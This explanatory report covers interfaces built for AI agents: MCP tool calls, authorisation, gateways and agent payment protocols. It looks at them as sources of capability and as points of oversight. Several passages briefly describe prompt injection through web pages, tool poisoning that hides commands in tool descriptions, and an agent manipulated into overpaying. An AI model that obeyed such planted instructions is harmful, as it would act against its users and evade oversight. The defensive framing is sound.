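# Machine-readable infrastructure for AI agents as a source of capability and a point of oversight

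## What is being built for AI agents, and why it is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in the world through software, not only in conversation. For example, a user might tell an agent to book a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent would search for flights, compare them and buy a ticket. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot work from a loosely worded instruction. People already use agents widely, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 products.

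The web's designers assumed that its visitors would be human. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, find that assumption in page layouts, in advertising that depends on human attention, and in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep software out. Software firms, payment networks and websites are now adding agent-facing interfaces, which give software agents their own way to use a service, separate from the pages and screens designed for people.

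These interfaces fall into three groups. Tool protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), are shared formats that services use to list the actions they offer and agents use to call them. Payment rails carry an agent's purchases along with evidence that a person authorised them, such as a mandate (a signed record of what the agent may buy). Web standards let a site publish rules for automated visitors and let an agent prove its identity to the site. The US standards agency, NIST, also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers open protocols and the security and identity of agents.

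Supporters claim that this infrastructure lets agents do more, sooner, and gives overseers natural places to check, record and limit what agents do. Both claims depend on the mechanics of how an agent acts.

### How a model acts

A language model produces output and nothing else. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the rule is that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, other software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* has the same arrangement, with a question about the weather in Paris as its example:

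1. A developer's program sends the model the user's question, together with a description of a weather tool and the one input it takes, a location.
2. The model returns a short message with the name of the tool and the location "Paris".
3. The program runs the weather lookup.
4. The program sends the result, 25 degrees, back to the model along with everything that came before.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or requests another tool, in which case the cycle starts again.

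An agent repeats this loop as it works, sometimes hundreds of times. The program in the middle is part of the agent's scaffolding, the software around a model that sends it context, runs the actions it chooses and returns the results. Whoever runs that program, usually the developer who built the agent, can inspect a request before executing it, keep a copy, or refuse to run it. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the action on its own servers, and the developer normally sees what happened only afterwards.

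Tools also create risk because they let a model act. Without them, a model can describe an email but cannot send one. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats every component of an agent as a source of both capability and risk, since each gain in capability also gives attackers more to exploit.

Tools often connect to an API, or application programming interface, which is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another. The company Duffel has an API that lets developers build flight booking into their own products, and Duffel's *Test your integration* gives a complete flight search. The request goes to a fixed web address. Its header contains an access token, a credential that lets a program act within stated permissions for a limited time. Its body contains the cabin class, the departure date, two airport codes and one adult passenger. The reply is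 a list of offers with no layout or buttons. A program can send only the requests that the API's owner has defined, so if Duffel had no request for choosing a seat, no program could choose one through Duffel.

### Booking a flight through pages made for people

Suppose a traveller wants a one-way business-class seat from Boston to Charlotte on 22 May. An agent that has only ordinary web pages to work with relies on computer use, which means reading the screen, clicking and typing. The toolset in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, scrolling, and zooming in on small text. The loop is the same as in the earlier weather example. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a left click at specific pixel coordinates. A program performs the click, and a new screenshot shows the model what changed.

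Even the search takes many steps. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a click-by-click log of a similar errand, in which one of Microsoft's small computer-use models searched for a hotel room on the travel site Orbitz. The search took 16 steps. Seven of them set the dates: one click to open the calendar, four to page forward to October, and one each for arrival and departure. The model typed the hotel's name twice, first into the search box and later into a filter. In the last step, it reported that the hotel had sold out, so the log ends before any payment.

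*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browsing agents, five commercial and two open-source, on a mock travel site with text boxes, date pickers, drop-down menus and radio buttons. All seven completed the flight booking. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, though Skyvern, one of the open-source agents, took up to ten on the flight booking. The trial is good evidence that agents can fill in such a form, but it doesn't show how a live airline would treat them, because the researchers owned the site and had no reason to block them.

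If the site requires an account, the developer can put the traveller's username and password into the model's instructions. Anthropic warns that logging in this way increases the risk of harm from prompt injection, in which text on a page, perhaps planted by an attacker, overrides what the user asked for.

Then the agent has to pay, and a payment is hard to undo. Awadallah and colleagues trained their models to treat payment as a "critical point". The model fills in what it can, asks the user for anything missing, and asks for permission before submitting unless the user has already given permission. Their previous model always stopped before such steps. This safeguard comes from the model's training. The travel site does not enforce it, and would presumably accept the same click from an agent that had not paused.

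### The same errand through interfaces made for software

The trip from Boston to Charlotte comes from *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with emotional customers, where the agent uses tools instead of web pages. The correct solution is a search call followed by a booking call. The search call takes the two airports and the date. The booking call takes the customer's ID, the flight, the cabin, the passenger's name and date of birth, the number of bags, whether to add insurance, and a reference to a credit card already on file. In the recorded conversation, the agent also looks up the customer's profile before booking a seat for $270.

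That airline exists only inside the benchmark. A working API demands somewhat more, and Duffel's *Getting Started with Flights* takes a developer through three requests:

1. A search request, with the route, dates, cabin and passengers, brings back a list of offers, each with its own ID.
2. A request for the chosen offer brings back its current price, because offers go stale quickly.
3. An order request contains the offer's ID, the amount and currency, and each passenger's name, date of birth, gender, email address and phone number. The reply includes the airline's booking reference.

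A single line of text replaces the calendar that took seven steps on Orbitz. The access token can stay in the program that sends the requests, so the model never has to handle a password. Duffel can also reject a request, and its published list of errors includes an expired access token, a duplicate booking and too little money in the account.

Duffel tells developers to collect the customer's payment themselves before creating the order. In the guide's example, the order then draws on a balance held with Duffel, and no field records that the traveller agreed to this flight at this price. Developers can take consent for granted when a person has just pressed a "buy" button, but if an agent chose the flight, somebody may later want proof that the traveller agreed. Payment systems for agents are largely an attempt to provide that proof.

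Duffel's guide is written for programmers. Before an agent can use such an API, somebody has to describe each request in terms a model can use. Sabre, a travel-technology company, has done this for its own booking system. Travel Weekly's *Sabre launches agentic AI solutions* reports on an MCP server through which travel agencies can connect their AI systems to search for and book flights. In May 2026 the travel company Mindtrip launched a consumer flight-booking service that uses Sabre's APIs, according to Sabre's *Mindtrip Launches Travel's First All-in-One Agentic AI Flight Booking Experience* (2026). The traveller describes a trip in a chat, gets a short list of flights, and checks out with PayPal in the same window, so a person still approves the purchase. The trade publication Skift's *Mindtrip Launches Sabre’s Agentic Flight Booking With In-Chat Checkout* treats the launch as a live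 test of whether travellers want to buy this way.

### Oversight, and what makes a chokepoint

"Oversight" covers four different jobs here, and an interface may be good for some of them and useless for others.

- Authentication is checking who is making a request, or on whose behalf. Duffel does it with the access token.
- Logging is keeping a record of each request and what came of it.
- A rate limit is a cap on how much one party may do in a given time, say a hundred searches a minute.
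- An audit is a later examination of the records to find out whether an agent and its operator kept to the rules.

The two versions of the errand differ in how access can be limited and what the logs record. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of an API can set authentication, access and rate limits separately for each kind of request, so a program might be allowed to search but not to buy. Access through a screen is harder to divide, because an agent using a person's account can usually reach everything that person can. The record of a Duffel order contains the flight, the price and the passengers. The record of the Orbitz search contains entries such as a left click at the point (867, 222), which is hard to interpret without the matching screenshot. Zhang and colleagues also see an advantage in screens, because a user can watch each click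 and step in, whereas API calls run out of sight.

All four jobs are easier if agents' activity comes together somewhere. A chokepoint, in the sense that matters here, meets three conditions:

1. Most of the relevant activity passes through it.
2. The party running it can see what passes.
3. That party can refuse.

Places that meet two of the three conditions are easy to find. A household's internet provider carries nearly all of its traffic and can cut it off, but encryption hides most of the content. An auditor with a company's complete logs can see everything that happened, but too late to stop it. Duffel sees every detail of an order and can reject it, but an agent it turns away can still use an airline's own website. An interface's coverage, the share of relevant agent activity that passes through it, has to be measured because it cannot be learned from the interface's specification.

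### Two claims and four views

People disagree about whether purpose-built interfaces make agents more capable. Some think agents are held back largely by their environment, and that such interfaces would help. Zhang and colleagues reason that every extra click is another chance for error and that errors compound, so a task that takes one call should succeed more often than the same task in 16 steps. If so, the same model can do more as services add these interfaces, and useful agents will arrive sooner than they would through better models alone. Others think general-purpose tools are enough. They expect a model that can operate a screen, write code, and run ordinary programs from a command line (a text interface to a computer) to manage without special interfaces, and they expect better models to shrink any remaining gap. The two views predict different results when the same model attempts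 the same task with and without a purpose-built interface.

The dispute about oversight is over who should have the power to refuse agents. Chan and colleagues argue for "agent infrastructure", systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with others, partly because limiting an agent's interactions also limits the harm it can do. On this view, the new interfaces are good places for oversight. Others worry that such control points give their holders too much power. A company could use the same controls that block dangerous agents to block a competitor's agents. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank New America, credits MCP with convenience and interoperability but warns that it also concentrates control over how agents connect and operate.

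How much purpose-built interfaces improve agents' capability affects how useful those interfaces are for oversight. If general-purpose tools are enough, an agent refused at one interface can use the web page instead, and coverage is low. If purpose-built interfaces become so much better that agents are hardly worth running without them, coverage rises. The control point then becomes more useful to an overseer, and its owner becomes harder to avoid.

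## How an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol

Sabre's booking server uses MCP, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Without a shared format, a developer who wants an agent to use ten services has to describe each one to the model and write ten programs to carry out the requests. With MCP, each service publishes its own descriptions, and any compatible agent can read them.

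A tool call involves two programs. The MCP client is the part of the agent's scaffolding that sends requests. The MCP server offers the tools and runs them, often by calling an ordinary API. Some servers run on the user's own computer and exchange text directly with the client. Requests to remote servers travel over the web, where other parties can check or block them.

### From the tool list to the answer

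The rules for tool calls are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification published on 28 July 2026. Suppose an airline runs a remote MCP server and an agent is looking for the flight from Boston to Charlotte.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list in which each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal definition of the inputs the tool accepts. A flight-search tool might take two airport codes and a date.
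2. The client adds the list to the model's context, the text that the model reads before producing output.
3. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client puts the model's choice into a `tools/call` request and sends it to the server.
5. The server checks the inputs, runs the search and returns the flights.
6. The client adds the result to the context, and the loop continues as in the earlier weather example.

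The server can also return an error for the model to correct. In one of the specification's examples, the departure date is in the past, and the error message includes today's date so that the model can try again. The server can also pause a call until the user provides input. The database company Supabase plans to use this feature to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

### What a request contains

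A gateway is a server placed between agents and the services they call, which can check, limit and record each request. The request in step 4 is what it would have to work with. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, which covers remote connections, the flight search could look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.airline.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
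Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_flights

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_flights",
    "arguments": {"from": "BOS", "to": "CLT", "date": "2027-05-22"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "TripPlanner", "version": "3.2"},
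      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b2d84f6e9a3310c5de42f8b1-5d2f9c0e71a64b38-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the blank line are headers, and the rest is the body.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST`, `Host` | The address of the MCP server |
| `Authorization` | The caller's access token, if the server demands one |
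| `Content-Type`, `Accept` | The data formats that the client sends and can receive |
| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | The edition of the protocol in use, repeated in the body |
| `Mcp-Method`, `Mcp-Name` | The kind of request and the tool, copied from the body |
| `jsonrpc`, `id` | The message format, and a number that matches the reply to the request |
| `method`, `name` | The kind of request and the tool that the server will run |
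| `arguments` | The inputs chosen by the model |
| `clientInfo` | The client software's name and version (recommended) |
| `clientCapabilities` | Optional features that the client supports (mandatory, even when empty) |
| `traceparent` | An identifier for following the call across systems (optional) |

Anyone can write "TripPlanner" in the `clientInfo` field. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this name and that nobody should base a security decision on it. In this request, the access token is the only evidence of who is calling.

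### What changed in July 2026

Until the July revision, a client had to open a session before calling a remote tool. The server could issue a session ID, which the client repeated in every later request. A service running on many machines had to send each client back to the same machine or keep a shared record of all sessions. The Model Context Protocol project's preview of the revision compares the old and new requests.

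The revision removed sessions. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any of the service's machines can handle it. An operator can therefore add machines as traffic grows. If a task needs information from earlier calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the server returns a basket number and the model includes it in the next call. Servers also specify how long a tool list stays valid, so clients don't have to keep fetching it.

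These changes should make servers cheaper to run at scale, though the evidence so far is mostly endorsements. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement quotes about twenty companies but gives no cost figures. The closest figures are from the hosting company Manufact, which reports that its software package shrank by about 83% and became 25% faster, and credits a redesigned developer library for those gains.

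The new `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers make calls easier to meter and control. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute. Previously, the gateway had to search the body of every message for the tool's name. Körbächer reports that in most cases he had seen, nobody wrote such rules and the traffic went ungoverned. Now a gateway can count requests by their headers, as ordinary web infrastructure has done for years. A server can also have clients copy chosen inputs into headers, such as the region where a query will run.

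Headers travel inside the encrypted connection, so an internet provider still can't read them. A gateway can read them only at a point where the traffic is unencrypted, so the agent's operator or the service has usually installed it.

A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body, so servers must reject any request in which the header and body don't match. Older versions of the protocol lack this check, so gateways should reject requests that use them. A matching header proves only that the client was consistent. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers warns that a model or an attacker may have chosen the values, and that servers must check them against the user's permissions.

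The revision also standardised the field names for trace identifiers. If every system passes on the value in `traceparent`, an investigator can link the agent's request to the server's work and to any further services the server called. Several developer kits already did this, but shared names make it possible to combine records from different companies' products.

At the same time, the project deprecated MCP's own logging feature, through which servers sent diagnostic messages to clients. The Model Context Protocol list of changes recommends replacing it with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives July 2027 as the earliest removal date. The change moves record-keeping into tools that companies already use, so a record exists only if somebody has set those tools up.

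### Access tokens and who grants them

An agent that books flights or reads files needs access to somebody's account. MCP's answer for remote servers is OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The client calls a protected server without an access token. The server refuses and points to an authorisation server, which may belong to another company.
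2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser.
3. The user logs in there and approves the permissions requested, such as reading files.
4. The authorisation server sends the client a short-lived code, and the client exchanges it for an access token.
5. The client attaches the access token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the standard, the authorisation server establishes who is asking and what they may do, and the MCP server enforces those permissions. An access token that only allows reading files doesn't let the agent change them. If the agent tries, the MCP server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the client can then ask the user for approval.

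Each access token is valid for one MCP server. A server must reject tokens issued for other servers, and it may not pass the tokens it receives to other services. Otherwise a careless or malicious server operator could reuse a customer's access elsewhere. The July revision also requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a reply, whenever the reply identifies one.

Individual approval suits consumers but is awkward for companies, because every employee has to approve every service and the security team has no central control. An optional extension, enterprise-managed authorisation, became stable in June 2026 and moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, the system that already handles staff logins. As Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes it, the employee logs in once. When the client needs access to a server, it sends a request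 to the identity provider, which checks the employee's role against company policy. If the policy allows access, the client receives a signed grant and exchanges it for an access token.

According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the extension, Okta is the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code also support it, as do servers from companies such as Figma and Atlassian. The "one auditable trail across every connector" promised in the announcement covers decisions about access. Tool calls go from the client to the server without passing through the identity provider, so a company that wants a record of them needs a gateway or the server's logs.

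Access may also continue after it is revoked, although the extension's documentation describes revocation as immediate. A busy server may reuse the result of its last check instead of checking the access token on every call. Körbächer points out that if the server keeps that result for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute, which is a long time for an agent.

### What the protocol leaves to implementers

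The specification distinguishes requirements for implementers from recommendations. Much of what an overseer would want is only recommended or is missing.

| Question | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call? | Servers must have "proper access controls" | Authorisation through OAuth is optional, and each operator decides whom to admit |
| How often? | Servers must limit the rate of calls | The operator sets the limit |
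| Does a person approve? | Nothing | A person should be able to refuse any call |
| Who is the caller? | A valid access token, on servers that use OAuth | Clients should give a name, which nobody verifies |
| What is recorded? | Nothing | Clients should log tool use for audit |
| How long do records last? | Nothing | The operator decides |

Even the protocol's requirements depend on voluntary compliance. A server with no rate limit breaks the rules, but it will still answer calls. An overseer who wants reliable records therefore needs another way to get them, such as a contract, a company policy or a law.

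### How many public servers authenticate callers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best independent count of live remote MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, sent each an MCP greeting, and confirmed 7,973 as live. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed key or token.

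The 40.55% is probably less serious than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records including names, addresses and phone numbers.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a higher figure, with 380 of 414 servers (92%) audited in July 2026 lacking OAuth. Some of these may still have required a credential, because a server with a fixed key also counts as lacking OAuth. The audit also left out servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, so the sample leans towards less protected servers. Padilla counted servers that required no credential at all in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared,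 which fits the impression that many public servers are short-lived experiments.

Neither study weights servers by use, so a student's demo counts as much as a service with a million customers, and neither includes servers inside company networks. The figures are good evidence that MCP doesn't guarantee authentication, but they don't measure what share of agents' calls is authenticated.

Servers that use OAuth can also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Nearly all had problems with automatic registration, which lets a new client sign itself up. An attacker could register a malicious program this way, trick a user into approving it, and receive the access the user granted. The researchers chose only servers with automatic registration, so the result may not hold for others. The July revision deprecated automatic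 registration, though it still works for now.

### Other security weaknesses

MCP places a tool's description in the model's context, where the model may treat it as an instruction. In an attack known as tool poisoning, someone hides a command in the description, such as one to read a private file before doing anything else. Like the web pages discussed earlier, the results of a call can also contain planted instructions. Körbächer warns that under the new caching rules, if a shared cache stores a poisoned tool list, every client that uses the cache will receive it until the list expires.

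A server can also change after a user has approved it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in MCP's public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised without changing their identifiers. This count includes rewritten descriptions, many of which are presumably harmless. The 370 servers that kept their names while moving to a different web host are more worrying, though Kraishan did not show that any of these moves was malicious. The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so users can't learn from it whether a tool they approved still does the same thing.

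Servers can also have ordinary software flaws, such as passing a model's input straight to a command line. Kraishan's automated scan of 14,353 servers' code flagged 11.1% for at least one serious weakness. Kraishan then hand-checked a sample to estimate the false alarms and lowered the figure to about 7.6%. Popular servers were only slightly safer than obscure ones, so popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety.

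A gateway can help with several of these problems by admitting only approved servers, blocking particular tools, and holding back any tool whose description has changed. It also becomes a target, since it handles many users' requests and often their access tokens.

### Adoption and stewardship

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's developer kits, the code libraries for building clients and servers, passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year. Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day.

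Downloads show that developers are building with MCP, but they are a poor measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same library again each time they test or install a program, so one team can account for thousands of downloads. Each downloaded copy may make no calls or millions of them. Downloads also don't measure how much agents do by other routes, which an overseer would need to know to estimate how much agent activity MCP covers. The release announcement includes a more informative figure, though from a single company. Agents now make nearly 20% of interactive queries at Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools.

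In December 2025, Anthropic transferred ownership of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Changes to the protocol go through public proposals, and a deprecated feature normally stays for at least twelve months. The Agentic AI Foundation can influence what compliant software must do, but it cannot turn off an agent, because calls don't pass through it. Only those running the clients, gateways, identity providers and servers can refuse a call.

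Other protocols connect agents to each other. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent publishes a "card" listing its skills, its address and how to authenticate. Another agent can then send it a task, track progress and collect the result. A travel agent might ask an airline's agent to rebook a cancelled trip without knowing which tools the airline's agent will use. A2A lets the airline's agent keep its internal steps private, so a gateway between the two agents would record the task and the outcome but not the tool calls, which would appear only in the airline's own records.

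## How an agent is authorised to pay

Ordinary card payments are designed for purchases where a person is present, so, like the earlier Duffel order, they don't prove that the customer agreed to what an agent bought. The shop sends the card details through a payment processor and a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines the payment. The evidence of consent is that somebody knew the card details and pressed "buy", sometimes after an extra check by the bank, such as a code sent to a phone. An agent can enter card details as easily as a person can. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also notes that the agent's request may not match what the user wanted, and that it is unclear who is accountable if the purchase goes wrong.

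Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy a certain model of running shoe, in size 10, for at most $120, within the next week. The agent finds a pair for $112. If the runner gave the agent a card number to pay with, the $120 limit exists only in the model's instructions, and the bank might approve a $400 charge as readily as a $112 one. Mastercard cites a viral video in which someone manipulates a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. One video doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a spending limit should be enforced outside the model.

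### Signed mandates

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the firms that handle the money how much the agent may spend and whom it may pay. Either can be open, setting limits for a future order, or closed, covering one specific order. Digital signatures make any later change to a mandate detectable.

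If the runner won't be around when the agent finds the shoes, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the product, a quantity of one and the allowed shops. The payment mandate sets the $120 maximum.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows both to the runner. The runner approves them, with a fingerprint for example, and the trusted surface signs them.
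3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with the shoes and the $112 price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key. The open mandates specify this key, so another program can't use them.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, a firm such as a digital wallet that supplies the means of payment. The credential provider checks the limit and issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
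6. The agent gives the shop the payment token and the checkout mandates. The shop checks the order against the runner's terms and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to this checkout.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A runner who is present can sign the closed mandates directly. AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page will often work just as well in that case.

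Following the format in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the contents of the runner's open payment mandate could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 12000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
      {"id": "shop_1", "name": "Example Running", "website": "https://shoes.example"}
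    ]},
    {"type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "HASH-OF-OPEN-CHECKOUT-MANDATE"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "AGENT-KEY-X", "y": "AGENT-KEY-Y"}},
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1797033600
}
```

The `reference` line links the payment to the matching checkout mandate, `cnf` contains the agent's public key, and the last two lines give the creation and expiry times, a week apart. The maximum is in cents, so 12000 means $120, and a program that read it as dollars would raise the runner's limit a hundredfold. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but a short example below the definition gives it as 100.50.

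The checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, doesn't include the $120 ceiling. This protects the runner, since a shop that knew the ceiling could charge $119. The protection is incomplete because a shop that acts as its own payment processor also receives the payment mandate.

A mandate can enforce only the conditions its format can express. AP2 identifies acceptable products by ID, so it can enforce a shoe size if each size has its own ID, as in the documentation's example. It can't check whether the shoes suit the runner. AP2 also forbids an agent from using a mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected, but a faulty agent could break this rule and try to buy two pairs. The credential provider would receive both requests and could refuse the second, though repeat purchases are the only case for which AP2 specifies how to keep count.

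The value of a mandate also depends on who vouches for the user's consent. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer that the shop trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the user signs with it. In the other, the agent's provider obtains consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but the signature proves only that the provider reported the user's consent. If the user later accuses the provider of misrepresenting the purchase, the main evidence will come from the provider itself.

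### Payment tokens and agent recognition on card networks

Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol keep the existing card system and add ways to recognise an agent. In outline, the shoe purchase would work like this:

1. The agent's developer registers with the card network. Visa vets agents before giving them a signing key, as VentureBeat reports. The networks list the matching public keys in directories that shops can consult.
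2. The runner links a card to the agent. The network issues a payment token to use in place of the card number.
3. The agent signs its requests to the shop. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that a tag in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop can have a company such as Cloudflare check the signature.
4. The agent submits the payment token at checkout. Mastercard can add a changing security code that fits into the ordinary card fields, so the shop needs no new code, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol.
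5. The network matches the payment token to the real card and asks the bank to approve the purchase.

The signature applies to one shop and one page and soon expires, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. In Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the agent can also send the shop any details the customer has agreed to share, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card already on file.

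None of these details sets a spending limit. The shop can tell from the signature that Visa has approved the agent and that the agent has come to pay, but not that the runner will not spend more than $120. The network or the bank has to enforce that limit separately, for instance by restricting the payment token.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, would add signed evidence of the limit. It has three layers:

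- The credential provider links the runner's card to a key on the runner's phone. This lasts about a year.
- The runner uses that key to sign the limits and authorise the agent. This lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, which last about five minutes. The network receives the payment details and the shop receives the order, and a shared code links them.

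If the runner approves the final order in person, the third layer is unnecessary and the second lasts only about 15 minutes. The scheme resembles AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that the two are compatible but that Verifiable Intent can work without AP2. In Mastercard's draft, software can enforce the amount and the shop, but product name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context". A pair in size 9 could therefore pass the checks if its product ID was among those the runner had approved.

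The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe announced in September 2025, also relies on restricted payment tokens. It connects a chat product to a shop's checkout. The runner would confirm the order in the chat, and Stripe would issue a token that works only at that shop, with limits on amount and time. The protocol was powering Instant Checkout in ChatGPT when Visa launched its own protocol that October, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*.

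### Payment inside a web request

A web server answers each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. The designers of the web reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s, but no suitable payment system existed. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase put the code to use in x402, a payment protocol. Payments are usually in a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to hold a fixed value. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto*, puts the share of agent payments made in USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the US dollar, at 98.8%.

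Polygon's *How it works* describes the exchange in version 2, which Coinbase now recommends. If a shoe shop accepted x402, the purchase would take these steps:

1. The agent sends its order to the shop's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its signing key, signs a transfer of exactly that amount to the shop. The agent then repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
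4. The server checks the transfer, or asks a third party called a facilitator to do so. According to Figment, which runs one, the checks cover the amount, the recipient, the currency and whether the payer has enough money.
5. The server or the facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers.
6. The server confirms the order and returns a receipt.

The terms in step 2 could look like this once decoded:

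```json
{
  "x402Version": 2,
  "resource": {
    "url": "https://shoes.example/orders/running-10",
    "description": "One pair of running shoes, size 10",
    "mimeType": "application/json"
  },
  "accepts": [{
    "scheme": "exact",
    "network": "eip155:8453",
    "amount": "112000000",
    "asset": "USDC-CONTRACT-ADDRESS",
    "payTo": "SHOP-WALLET-ADDRESS",
    "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
  }]
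}
```

The amount is in millionths of a dollar, and the network code refers to Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. The terms include the shop's price, but the runner's $120 limit appears nowhere in the exchange. The wallet software has to enforce that limit, or the runner can put only $120 in the wallet. The facilitator checks that the agent is paying what the shop asked, so it would accept a $400 payment for a $400 pair.

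The facilitator never holds the money, and Cloudflare describes it as optional. A facilitator can refuse to process a payment, but the server can then use another facilitator or submit the transfer itself. *Payment Auth Scheme* (September 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes a separate payment scheme around the same status code. It includes a reply for cases in which the payment is valid but the server's policy still denies access.

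x402 is better suited to very small purchases than to buying shoes. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) notes that the fee on a three-cent card payment could exceed the payment, whereas settling in USDC on Base costs less than a cent.

### What each party knows and can do

The designs can be combined. AP2's sample code includes one purchase by card and another through x402, for example. On their own, they differ as follows:

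| | AP2 mandates | Card-network payment tokens | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the runner signs | The limits or the final order | The limits or the final order under Verifiable Intent; otherwise nothing in the agent's signed requests | Nothing for each purchase, if the agent controls the wallet |
| What the shop sees | Proof that the order fits the runner's terms | A registered agent and a payment token | A wallet address and a payment |
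| What the network and bank see | The payment, and possibly the payment mandate | The card, the shop and the amount | Usually nothing, because the payment bypasses them |
| Who enforces the $120 limit | The credential provider, and the network where one is involved | The network or bank, if the limit reaches them | The runner's wallet |
| What record remains | Signed mandates and receipts | The card transaction and any signed requests the shop keeps | A public transfer that doesn't mention the shoes |
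| Who can reverse the payment | Depends on the payment method | The bank, through a card dispute | Only the shop, by sending a refund |
| Who can freeze it | The credential provider can refuse a payment token | The bank or network can block the card or payment token | The stablecoin's issuer can freeze an address |
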